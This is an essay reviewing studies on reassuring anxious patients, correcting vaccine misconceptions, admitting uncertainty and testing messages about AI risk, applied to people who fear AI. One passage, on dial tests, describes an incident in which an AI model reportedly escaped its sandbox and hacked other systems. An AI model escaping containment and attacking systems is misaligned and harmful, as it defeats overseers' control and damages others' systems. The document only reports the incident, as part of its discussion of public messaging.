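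A normal test result may not reassure patients who have already decided what is wrong. In *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients’ reassurance*, Petrie, Müller and colleagues (2007) therefore tried explaining the meaning of a normal result in advance. They randomly divided 92 patients with chest pain in Auckland, New Zealand, into three groups before an exercise test of the heart. One group received the clinic's standard information sheet. Another received a pamphlet about what a normal result would mean and what else can cause chest pain. The third received the pamphlet and had a short discussion with a health psychologist, who asked whether they had questions. She told them that pain can be real without coming from the heart, and that a normal result would mean their risk of coronary disease was as low as anyone's.

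A month later, 69% of the discussion group counted as reassured, compared with 40% of the pamphlet group and 35% of the group given standard information. "Reassured" meant scoring above the middle of the whole sample, so the percentages compare reassurance between the groups but don't measure how many people felt at ease. Fewer people in the discussion group still had chest pain. The researchers excluded 15 patients with abnormal results, which left fewer than 30 in each group, and they called the trial a proof of principle that needed repeating.

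In *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, Hicks, Cocks and colleagues (2014) adapted the discussion for 120 patients at a chest pain clinic in Manchester, England. This time every patient received a pamphlet, and half also had the discussion with a nurse. The table gives the average scores at one month on the same five questions, where 50 means complete reassurance.

| | Auckland | Manchester |
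|---|---|---|
| Who led the discussion | health psychologist | nurse |
| Whose scores counted | patients with normal results | all patients, including those with heart disease |
| Standard information | 34.4 | no such group |
| Pamphlet | 38.4 | 33.7 |
| Pamphlet and discussion | 43.4 | 34.2 |

The discussion made no real difference in Manchester, and at six months the pamphlet group was very slightly ahead. Hicks and colleagues concluded that a larger British trial would not be worthwhile. The psychologist may have been better at the conversation than the nurse, or the Auckland result may have been partly luck. The discussion's effect may also have faded before diagnosis, because more than half of the Manchester patients had to come back for further tests first. Since everyone in Manchester had the pamphlet, the trial can't show whether explaining results in advance is better than not explaining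 them.

Neither trial tested the effect of asking patients about their specific fears. The psychologist and the nurse made the same points to every patient, and the pamphlet made those points too. A discussion that only repeats a pamphlet may add little. A better test would have one group of clinicians first ask each patient what they think is wrong, then fit the explanation to the answer.

The evidence that explanation itself helps is better, at least for back pain. *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance* (Traeger et al., 2015) combined trials in which practitioners taught patients about their condition. The health policy blog The Incidental Economist quotes its conclusion that structured teaching by trained practitioners reassured patients more than usual care did. Practitioners had to teach 17 patients to prevent one later visit, which makes teaching about as effective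 as testing people with indigestion, and presumably much cheaper.

### When reassurance has to be repeated

Reassurance can help keep some people's anxiety going. People with health anxiety take ordinary bodily sensations as signs of serious disease, can't stop thinking about their health, and repeatedly ask doctors, friends or websites whether they are ill. Each answer brings relief, which makes asking again more tempting. When the relief fades and they notice another twinge, they ask again.

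Psychologists compare seeking reassurance to the avoidance seen in phobias. Someone who is afraid of dogs feels better each time he crosses the road to avoid one, but he never learns that he could have walked past it. Similarly, a person who asks for reassurance whenever she feels uncertain never learns that she could have tolerated the uncertainty until it passed.

*Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) looked for this cycle in 95 people whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. The researchers recorded two appointments with each patient and measured anxiety before and after the first one, a week later, and before the second. About a third of the patients were about as anxious about their health as people in psychological treatment, and these patients reported more symptoms to their doctors.

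Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of the appointments. Anxiety fell straight after the first appointment but had returned to its original level before the second. The size of the immediate fall was unrelated to the amount or kind of reassurance the doctor gave, so some of it may have been relief that the appointment was over.

In the simple analysis, unprompted reassurance, such as "you look well" when the patient had not raised a concern, predicted higher anxiety by the next appointment. When the researchers adjusted for other factors, the link was weak enough to be due to chance. A further analysis suggested that anxiety rose after unprompted reassurance mainly in patients who were already the most anxious. The doctors had not given anxious patients more of this reassurance, so that can't explain the result. Still, with 95 patients and several analyses, the finding is only suggestive.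 Anxiety also tended to rise over the following week when the doctor had responded to a symptom with a plan, such as more tests. Patients may have taken the plan as a sign that the doctor was worried too.

Asking a doctor about a new lump after cancer is sensible. Stark and colleagues regard reassurance-seeking as harmful only when it becomes a lasting cycle. For patients whose health anxiety keeps coming back, van Ravesteijn, Lucassen and olde Hartman (2013) suggest considering cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness-based therapy, which can help them notice how they seek reassurance.

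None of these studies involved fear of AI, but the cycle doesn't seem to depend on the fear being about illness. Suppose the student messages a researcher every night to ask whether the latest model means the end is near. Even careful, specific answers might reinforce the habit, because by the tenth night the student wants relief more than information. It would be different if he asked a new question because something new had happened. But new things happen often in AI, so it is hard to tell whether he is looking for information or reassurance.

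### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Doctors can often rule out the disease a patient fears. In the trials that Rolfe and Burton combined, the share of patients with a serious disease such as cancer ranged from under 0.5% to 3%. That is not far below the 5% chance that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave to extinction or something similarly bad. But a doctor can look inside the stomach with a camera, while tests of today's AI models give only indirect evidence about later ones.

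Because the fears in these trials were mostly unfounded, researchers could treat a reassured patient as a success. Three of the five questions in the Auckland and Manchester trials measured how worried patients were, how strongly they believed something was wrong with their heart, and how reassured they felt. If someone used similar questions to compare replies to fears about AI, a confident false promise might score better than an honest answer.

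Lasting pain with no clear cause is a closer parallel, since the clinician doesn't know what will happen either. Belton and colleagues recommend that clinicians share that uncertainty with patients and avoid promising that everything will be all right unless they know it will. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people watched videos of a doctor discussing a headache. Hearing about unlikely but frightening diagnoses worried some viewers, while others felt reassured that the doctor had been thorough.

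Doctors also start with more trust. Dutch patients register with a single practice and often see the same GP for years. Some of the patients Giroldi and colleagues interviewed trusted their doctor because he knew their whole history or had never made a mistake. An AI expert answering a stranger's question has no such relationship with them.

Finally, unlike a doctor treating chest pain, an AI company makes the thing that people fear. Medicine has a partial parallel in fears about treatment, including vaccines, because the doctor recommends what the patient fears. In the Dutch study, fear of treatment was the only worry that no reassuring belief directly countered, and patients did not tell their doctors that they were worried about their medication. With so few patients, this may be a coincidence, but people may also find it awkward to tell someone that they are afraid of what he is offering.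 If an employee of an AI company asks people what worries them, they may mention jobs, films and the news but not their worries about his company.

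## Experiments on listening, correcting and admitting uncertainty

Researchers have compared ways of answering vaccine fears that rest on false claims. These experiments come closer to testing the advice to find the specific concern than the clinical trials of reassurance do. But most measured whether people agreed to a vaccine or thought well of the speaker, and few measured whether anyone felt less afraid.

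### The empathetic refutational interview

Psychologists in a European research project designed the empathetic refutational interview, a four-step conversation for health professionals. It builds on motivational interviewing, a counselling method first used to treat addiction. In motivational interviewing, counsellors draw out a person's own reasons for change through open questions, affirmation and summaries, and ask permission before giving information. The empathetic refutational interview adds telling people that they are wrong, which motivational interviewing leaves out.

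*Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview* (Holford, 2022) gives the reasons for each step. The doctor first asks open questions to elicit the concern and listens for its "attitude root", the fear, value or loyalty that makes the argument attractive. One patient may call vaccination a plot because he sees plots in many places, and another may reject it because she resents the government telling her what to do. The developers also hoped that explaining a belief would make people less sure of it, since people often discover they can't explain what they thought they understood.

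Next, the doctor affirms whatever is true or reasonable in the patient's position. Doctors do prescribe some medicines too often, for example, and a doctor can say so without agreeing that they overuse vaccines. Third, the doctor refutes the misconception by explaining why it is wrong and offering a better explanation. If a patient suspects a cover-up, the doctor might point out that independent experts assess vaccine safety and that anyone can look up the reported side effects. The doctor gives general facts, such as how dangerous the disease is, only after these steps.

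Holford does not recommend starting a consultation with the interview. Studies have found that more patients accept a vaccine when the doctor assumes they will have it ("Let's administer your vaccinations today"), so the interview is for those who then decline. A conversation about fear of AI has no comparable default action to start from.

The four steps suit the parent who believes a company employee is typing the chatbot's replies. An expert could ask what he fears, agree that he should know who is talking to his son, explain that software writes the replies, and tell him which settings he can change. The steps work poorly for the translator because she has no misconception to refute. An expert who has learned the interview as a routine may invent one for her to reach step three.

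### Four experiments with a fictional doctor

*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (Holford, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) reports four online experiments. The developers ran them in 2022 to test the steps with 2,545 people, most of whom opposed vaccination or were undecided. None of the participants spoke to a doctor. In the last three experiments, they read a reply from a fictional Dr Jones to a man called Tom, who had argued against vaccines.

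| Experiment | People | What the interview group did | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 | explained, link by link, why they held their view | listing reasons for the view |
| 2 | 1,100 | read a reply that affirmed Tom's concern and refuted his argument | a bare statement that vaccines are safe and effective |
| 3 | 519 | went through all four steps | writing about music they disliked, then the bare statement and the same facts |
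| 4 | 700 | went through all four steps | a control group, a group given only facts, and a group given a blunt refutation |

The first experiment found little evidence that explaining a belief weakens it. Support for the anti-vaccine arguments fell by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale whether people explained their view or just listed reasons. Those who explained their view felt slightly less able to justify it, but neither group changed its mind about vaccines. In the third experiment, support for the arguments fell just as much among people who had been writing about music. The drop was probably a statistical effect, because the researchers had picked the arguments that each person rated highest, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. Asking people about their views may still be worthwhile, because the doctor learns what to answer.

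In the second experiment, people found the affirming refutation much more compelling than the bare statement. The average ratings were 0.92 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), so a typical reader of the affirming refutation rated it higher than about four in five readers rated the bare statement. The effect on support for the doctor's position was 0.41 overall, and was larger among people with a negative view of the Covid-19 vaccine (0.49) than among those with a positive one (0.14). But readers of the two replies ended up with the same opinion of Tom's argument and the same attitudes to vaccination.

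The bare statement was also a weak comparison because Dr Jones gave no reasons in it, whereas the affirming reply contained a paragraph of them. The reasons could therefore account for the whole effect. To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the affirmation, the fourth experiment added a blunt reply. It made the same case as the affirming reply but opened with "That's not true" and used colder language.

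| Average rating in experiment 4 | Bare statement | Blunt refutation | Affirming refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reply (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 |
| How compelling it was (1 to 7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 |
| Openness to hearing more (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Trust in the doctor (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 |

About two thirds of the gain in how compelling people found the reply came when it gave reasons, before it also affirmed Tom. Affirmation made more difference to the support rating. After the researchers adjusted for people's earlier views and their trust in doctors, support was the only rating on which the affirming reply beat the blunt one by more than chance could easily explain.

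Willingness to be vaccinated barely changed in any group. On a combined score, it rose by 0.13 points after the full interview, 0.09 after the blunt refutation, 0.15 after the facts alone and 0.02 in the control group, so a page of facts did as well as all four steps of the interview. In the third experiment, the interview group gained slightly more than the comparison group (0.24 points against 0.16), but only on a combined score that the researchers had not planned to use. *Pioneering research reveals empathetic communication can help overcome vaccine hesitancy*, a University of Bristol press release, says that about 12% of people became more willing to be vaccinated after the interview, compared with those who received the factual approach, but the fourth experiment doesn't support this.

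These experiments also can't show whether it helps to answer a person's own concern. In the third and fourth experiments, Tom voiced the two arguments that each participant had supported most, so every reply was relevant. There was no comparison group that read equally good replies to arguments they didn't hold.

### Thirty doctors in Romania

*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in real consultations. Ten Romanian family doctors had six hours of training in the empathetic refutational interview, ten had six hours in motivational interviewing, and ten had no training. The doctors then talked with 334 hesitant patients about the flu vaccine or, more often, the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. Nurses gave the patients questionnaires before and after.

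| Willingness to be vaccinated | Refutational interview | Motivational interviewing | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 105 | 127 | 102 |
| Average before | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.39 |
| Raw gain | 1.79 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| Average after (the two rows above added) | 5.99 | 6.26 | 5.82 |
| Average after, adjusted for the starting level | 6.24 | 6.06 | 5.46 |

Patients given the refutational interview finished only slightly more willing than the patients of untrained doctors. Their raw gain was four times as large mainly because they had started out much less willing than the other patients. A group that starts low has more room to rise. It is also likely to rise without any help, because some people score low on a first questionnaire by chance, perhaps after reading an alarming article that morning, and give a more typical answer the next time (regression to the mean).

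Fasce and colleagues adjusted for patients' starting levels of willingness and for the tendency of patients of the same doctor to resemble each other. After this, patients in the refutational group were half a standard deviation more willing than patients of untrained doctors, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The difference for motivational interviewing was 0.38 standard deviations, which fell just short of statistical significance. The two estimates are too close to show that either method is better.

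The results for attitudes to vaccines were weaker. The raw gains were 1.23 points for the refutational interview, 0.96 for motivational interviewing and 0.28 for no training, but after adjustment neither trained group clearly differed from the untrained one.

Patients of doctors trained in motivational interviewing were 34 percentage points more likely to book a vaccination appointment than patients of untrained doctors. For doctors trained in the refutational method, the advantage was 28 points, which could be due to chance. Again, the results of the two methods hardly differed.

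The groups did not differ clearly in how satisfied patients were or in whether they still had doubts. The question about doubts most closely measured whether the doctor had dealt with the patient's concern, so the lack of a clear difference counts against the idea that either method resolves worries better than an ordinary long talk. However, doubts were measured with a single yes-or-no question.

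Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for how the groups were formed. The doctors chose their own groups based on how much time they had, and a doctor who gives up a Saturday for training may already be better with reluctant patients. One doctor in the refutational group admitted to choosing patients who could follow the discussion. The untrained doctors also gave their patients far more time than usual, and half of those supposedly hesitant patients booked an appointment. Time and attention may explain much of the outcome in all three groups.

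The doctors' accounts give some support to asking patients about their concerns. One doctor who had learned the refutational interview said that patients are reluctant for different reasons, and that most of the things doctors expect to upset patients don't. This is one doctor's impression, but it is consistent with the Dutch patients who never told their GPs they were worried about their medication.

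### Motivational interviewing in maternity wards

Larger studies have tested motivational interviewing with new parents. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) describes 20-minute conversations with parents in four Quebec hospitals, a day or two after the birth. Of 1,223 parents, 78% said beforehand that they would certainly vaccinate their baby at two months, and 90% said so afterwards. Their average hesitancy score fell from 27 to 16 out of 100.

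The researchers had randomly assigned a similar number of parents to ordinary care, but they did not question them again because earlier work had suggested that the standard brochure doesn't change parents' views.

In a French trial, Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 733 mothers to either a conversation with a trained midwife or a four-page leaflet (*A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*). Vaccine hesitancy fell by 11.4 points after the conversation and by 5.5 points after the leaflet. The conversation therefore accounted for about 5.8 points, about half the effect that a before-and-after study would have shown. The leaflet may have informed some mothers, and others may have given more agreeable answers the second time because they knew what the midwives hoped to hear.

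The conversation reduced hesitancy most among the most hesitant mothers, with a net effect of about 10 points. Among the least hesitant, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. The effect was also larger for mothers who had not studied beyond high school (9.3 points) than for those who had (2.7 points). A leaflet may be enough for people who are used to learning from leaflets, while others may need to talk to someone.

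Whether parents later vaccinate is stronger evidence than what they say on a ward. In an earlier Quebec study, about 7% more babies had all their vaccines at seven months if their mothers had taken part in the conversation. But according to the review *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, the comparison group was made up of mothers who had been screened out by staff or had not agreed to take part. Mothers who don't want to discuss vaccines may already be less likely to vaccinate.

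Motivational interviewing also steers people towards a goal. The French midwives respected the mothers' right to decide, but they tried to steer the conversation towards vaccination. That is defensible for childhood vaccines, where the evidence is strong. An expert talking to the student has no comparable goal, because nobody has established how worried the student ought to be. The method would fit better if the translator said she wanted to retrain but kept putting it off, because then the goal would be her own.

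### What people learn from a short course

The French midwives trained over two months, with online lessons, a two-and-a-half-day workshop and feedback on a recorded conversation. An AI researcher who sometimes answers worried strangers will not do that, so the results of shorter training are more relevant.

In an online trial, researchers randomly assigned 167 British and Finnish health professionals to read examples of the refutational interview and 180 to read about a standard approach based on facts. Afterwards, the first group used more affirmations than the second, but they were no more likely to look for the root of a patient's attitude, correct a misconception or give facts, and they found anti-vaccine arguments just as hard to refute. An AI expert who learned only to use affirmations might tell the student "I can see why that frightens you" and then answer a fear that he had guessed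 at without asking.

An hour of in-person practice may teach more, but the evidence is limited. Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, randomly assigned 61 British health professionals, nearly all nurses, to a one-hour module on the interview or to the communication module already in their course. Confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups. Those who learned the interview said it gave them techniques and a structure for the conversation, while the others mentioned knowing where to find information. The researchers did not measure what either group then said to patients.

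### Listening without tailoring

The trials in Romania and France gave patients more attention, more sympathy and more relevant information all at once, and any of these might have helped. A field experiment on immigration isolated the effect of listening.

Earlier experiments had given political campaigners reason to think that listening helps to persuade people. Conversations that used only arguments did not change voters' attitudes to immigrants, but conversations that added a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories slightly reduced prejudice for at least four months. The experiments could not show whether the stories or the lack of judgement caused the reduction.

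In *Listen for a change* (2025), Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested listening and persuasive storytelling separately. Professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds* (2025), they discussed whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers randomly and independently assigned whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser would listen to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgement.

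Good listening made people think better of the canvasser, become less defensive and give the conversation more thought. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and these effects were still there five weeks later. But the story was just as effective when the canvasser had not listened well.

This is the best evidence against the belief that being heard out changes people's minds. It also fits the 2022 vaccine experiments, in which affirmation increased support for Dr Jones's reply but did little to improve people's views of vaccines.

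The experiment does not test the advice about AI, however. Listening can make people more receptive to what the speaker says next, or it can lead the speaker to say something different, and Santoro and colleagues tested only the first effect. Random assignment determined whether a participant heard the story, so a canvasser who had just learned that someone was worried about the cost to taxpayers could not decide to talk about costs instead. The equivalent for AI would be an expert who listens patiently to the translator and then gives her a prepared talk about extinction.

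Three of the same researchers have treated tailoring as a separate question. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Persuasion-Oriented Listening* describes their project, also on attitudes to undocumented immigrants, in which the persuader listens for the other person's concerns and changes the appeal to suit them. That would be a much closer test of responding to a person's specific concern.

### Chatbots that answer a person's own reasons

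In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested a chatbot that responded to each person's own reasons for a belief. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average compared with a control group that talked to the chatbot about an unrelated subject, and the effect had not faded two months later.

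Knowing a person's reasons would help because the reply could address them. For example, someone who thinks the US government destroyed the World Trade Center may rely on the claim that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. The useful reply is that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. A general article about why people believe in conspiracies would not contain this fact, and a human expert might not know it.

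The experiment did not show whether stating the reasons made a difference, because everyone stated them, including the people who went on to talk about something else. *Just the Facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the chatbot's instructions to test which part of the conversation mattered. Most of the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without using facts or evidence, which suggests that the effect came mostly from the evidence. Asking first may help the chatbot choose the right evidence, but that explanation still needs a direct test.

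Other work suggests that adapting a message to its reader adds little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes two experiments from May 2024 with a total of 3,681 people. Messages written by AI shifted participants' political attitudes, but customised messages and interactive conversations were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. But customising a message to someone's traits and general outlook is different from answering the reason she has just given. For example, a translator in her forties may not be interested in what usually appeals to people of her age and profession.

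Chatbots have had smaller effects on attitudes than on conspiracy beliefs. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, a chatbot asked people about their experience of immigration and told them about an immigrant. Compared with a conversation about smartphones, this reduced prejudice among 1,108 adults by only 0.12 standard deviations, and by about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale five weeks later. If the same is true of fears about AI, an expert is more likely to correct the parent's belief about who writes the replies than to change how he feels about his son confiding in a machine.

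Another reason to be careful in applying the conspiracy results to AI is that most conspiracy theories are about past events, for which investigators have collected evidence. The student's fear is about the future, and some experts share it. A chatbot that argued him out of it with the same confidence would give him a false impression of how much anyone knows.

### Corrections and the backfire effect

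Some people avoid correcting others because they have heard of the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the idea well known. In one of its experiments, conservative Americans who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did.

Later researchers have seldom been able to reproduce this. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and none backfired. In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), Schmid and Betsch ran six experiments on how to answer someone who denies scientific findings in front of an audience. Leaving the denier unanswered did the most damage. Giving the facts or exposing the denier's rhetorical tricks helped, and neither backfired,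 even in groups that might have been expected to resist.

The designers of the refutational interview cite the danger of backfire as a reason to leave the correction until the third step. Their own fourth experiment suggests the danger is small. Readers who saw Dr Jones begin with "That's not true" became slightly more willing to be vaccinated, on average. There are still good reasons to ask before correcting, mainly that the expert may otherwise correct something the person doesn't believe.

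Holford cites a meta-analysis which found that people revise a scientific misconception more readily when they learn why it is wrong as well as what is right. Telling the parent "No employee reads the chat as it happens" is therefore weaker than saying that and then explaining how the software produces a reply. Researchers have paid a great deal of attention to whether the myth or the fact should come first, but the order seems to make little difference.

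Correcting a person's false belief can leave their decision unchanged, or even push it the other way. In a 2014 experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, parents who read that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella does not cause autism became less likely to believe that it does. But the intention to vaccinate fell among parents with the most negative attitudes to vaccines. They may have had other objections, which the correction brought to mind without answering. This is a reason to ask "Is there something else?" after a correction as well as before it.

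### Saying that nobody knows

Corrections help only where the facts are known. An honest expert has to say that nobody has answers to many of people's fears about AI, and may worry that admitting this will frighten people more.

*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, 2021) measured the effect of admitting uncertainty during a real crisis. In May and June 2020, 1,497 American adults each read one of five messages about COVID-19. One gave basic information without mentioning uncertainty. Another added that scientists were unsure how severe the pandemic would be, how it would develop and how far anyone could control it. The other three also stated this uncertainty, and each added a different message meant to soften it: that such uncertainty is normal and expected, that science would make progress, or that people should look after one another.

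Admitting uncertainty made people slightly more worried and made infection seem slightly more likely. It did not make them less willing to wash their hands or avoid crowds, and if anything it made them a little more willing to accept a future vaccine.

Readers of the hopeful message were still more worried than those who had read nothing about uncertainty, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For an AI expert, the equivalent would be to admit that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and then add that researchers are making great progress. Han's result gives no reason to expect that mentioning the progress would undo the worry caused by the admission.

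Telling readers that uncertainty is normal looked more promising. The idea comes from research on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of risks whose probability is unknown. People seem to mind such a risk more when they suspect that somebody else knows the probability, so it may help to hear that nobody does. On average, readers of this message were more worried than those who had read nothing about uncertainty and less worried than those who had read about the uncertainty alone, but neither difference was clear. The experiment therefore can't show that the extra words had any effect. They had made no difference in an earlier study by Han and others about an imaginary virus.

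The phrase may also suit a pandemic better than it suits AI. Scientists have seen many epidemics, and they usually learn more within months. Telling the student that uncertainty is to be expected would sound like an excuse, and he might reasonably answer that it isn't normal for companies to build something when nobody knows whether they can control it.

Han measured worry and intentions but not trust, which many scientists expect to lose if they admit what they don't know. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Giving a range of figures reduced trust less than saying vaguely that the true number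 could be higher or lower. The experiments used measured quantities such as unemployment, so the results may not apply to the chance of extinction, which has not been measured.

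## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers and campaigners have also tested messages about AI itself. Most wanted to know what makes people more concerned or more willing to support regulation. An expert who only wants to inform someone can still learn from the results, but a message that raises concern may not leave anyone better informed.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

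Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If they are right, an expert who answered the student's fear on the radio would make listeners care less about what happens to the translator. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

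Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that the material would be equally lively on every topic.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People who read these headlines still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

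One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, rating them 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many, a few will seem to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

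Worrying more about one AI risk doesn't seem to make people worry less about others, at least in the minutes after reading a headline. The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction draws money or regulators' attention away from present harms, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. For the expert on the radio, the likelier side effect is that the parent, who had been thinking only about his son's chatbot, becomes slightly more worried about extinction as well.

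### Messages that move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The team included people from two campaign organisations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State. They wanted to mobilise the public, hoping that pressure over everyday harms would lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

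The experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups.

The method only ranks the messages against each other. The researchers did not offer participants a petition, so the ranking doesn't show how many people any message would have persuaded to sign one. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. Each theme also had only three messages. One unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health, so three different messages about extinction might have done better.

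Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. A simpler possibility is that many people find the danger hard to believe.

Belief in the risks seems to have mattered in the dial tests that the consultancy Engagious ran in July and August 2026. In a dial test, members of a small group turn a dial up or down to show their reaction as they listen. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script argued that Americans should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment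 meant to contain it) and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering.

Engagious gives no figures for this effect. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. Someone who wants to inform people would have to add that, although the incident shows a model can escape and break in, it doesn't show that one could kill everybody. The incident was real, unlike the simulated break-in described earlier, so a listener who hears "AI hacked a company" should find out which story the person means before calling it false.

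### The Harvard event

The largest reported change came from a much longer message, delivered at a Harvard book event in March 2026 where Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

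Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if nobody restrains AI companies, rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the evening was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

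| How much they already knew about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Before the event, their estimates were similar to everyone else's, but afterward people who knew less about the topic tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more. Experts' estimates fell, but this means little because the result comes from only two people.

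Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could make newcomers more certain whether or not he was right. Nobody knows the true probability, so the survey can't show whether their estimates became more accurate.

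The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its estimates began far above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. There was no control group, and some of the rise could come from listeners wanting to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people reporting the results. It would be useful to compare this audience with one that heard an equally able sceptic.

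### Tone, detail and wording

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read articles about catastrophic risk from AI, one frightening, one hopeful and one mixed, and the fourth read nothing. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most: 9% of its readers rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. But people found it less credible than the other articles, which weakened its effect. All three articles increased support for regulating AI, by amounts too similar to tell apart. The hopeful one seems to have done so partly by convincing people that regulation could work. The study used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences.

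A warning may not worry people much if they don't believe it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, they told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Overall, people given a date were only modestly more worried about losing work to technology than those given no date. Of the three groups given a date, only the 2060 group was clearly more worried, perhaps because the nearer dates seemed far-fetched. An early date can still be right for some people, possibly including some translators, even if it sounds far-fetched.

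In a study led by Tabi Ward, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk. Concern rose after every kind of story, and slightly more (by 0.06 points) when the story was about one person than when it gave statistics. The difference appeared to come from how vivid people found the stories. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one about a hypothetical future, so a story's power to compel readers is little evidence of how often such things happen.

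Experts also worry about their choice of verbs, since telling the student that a model "thinks" or "decides" may strengthen his idea that it will wake up and hate people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages of articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-like language, and the rest read the same content without it. For example, where the first version said that nobody understands how the models "think", the second referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control, or whether AI will replace workers.

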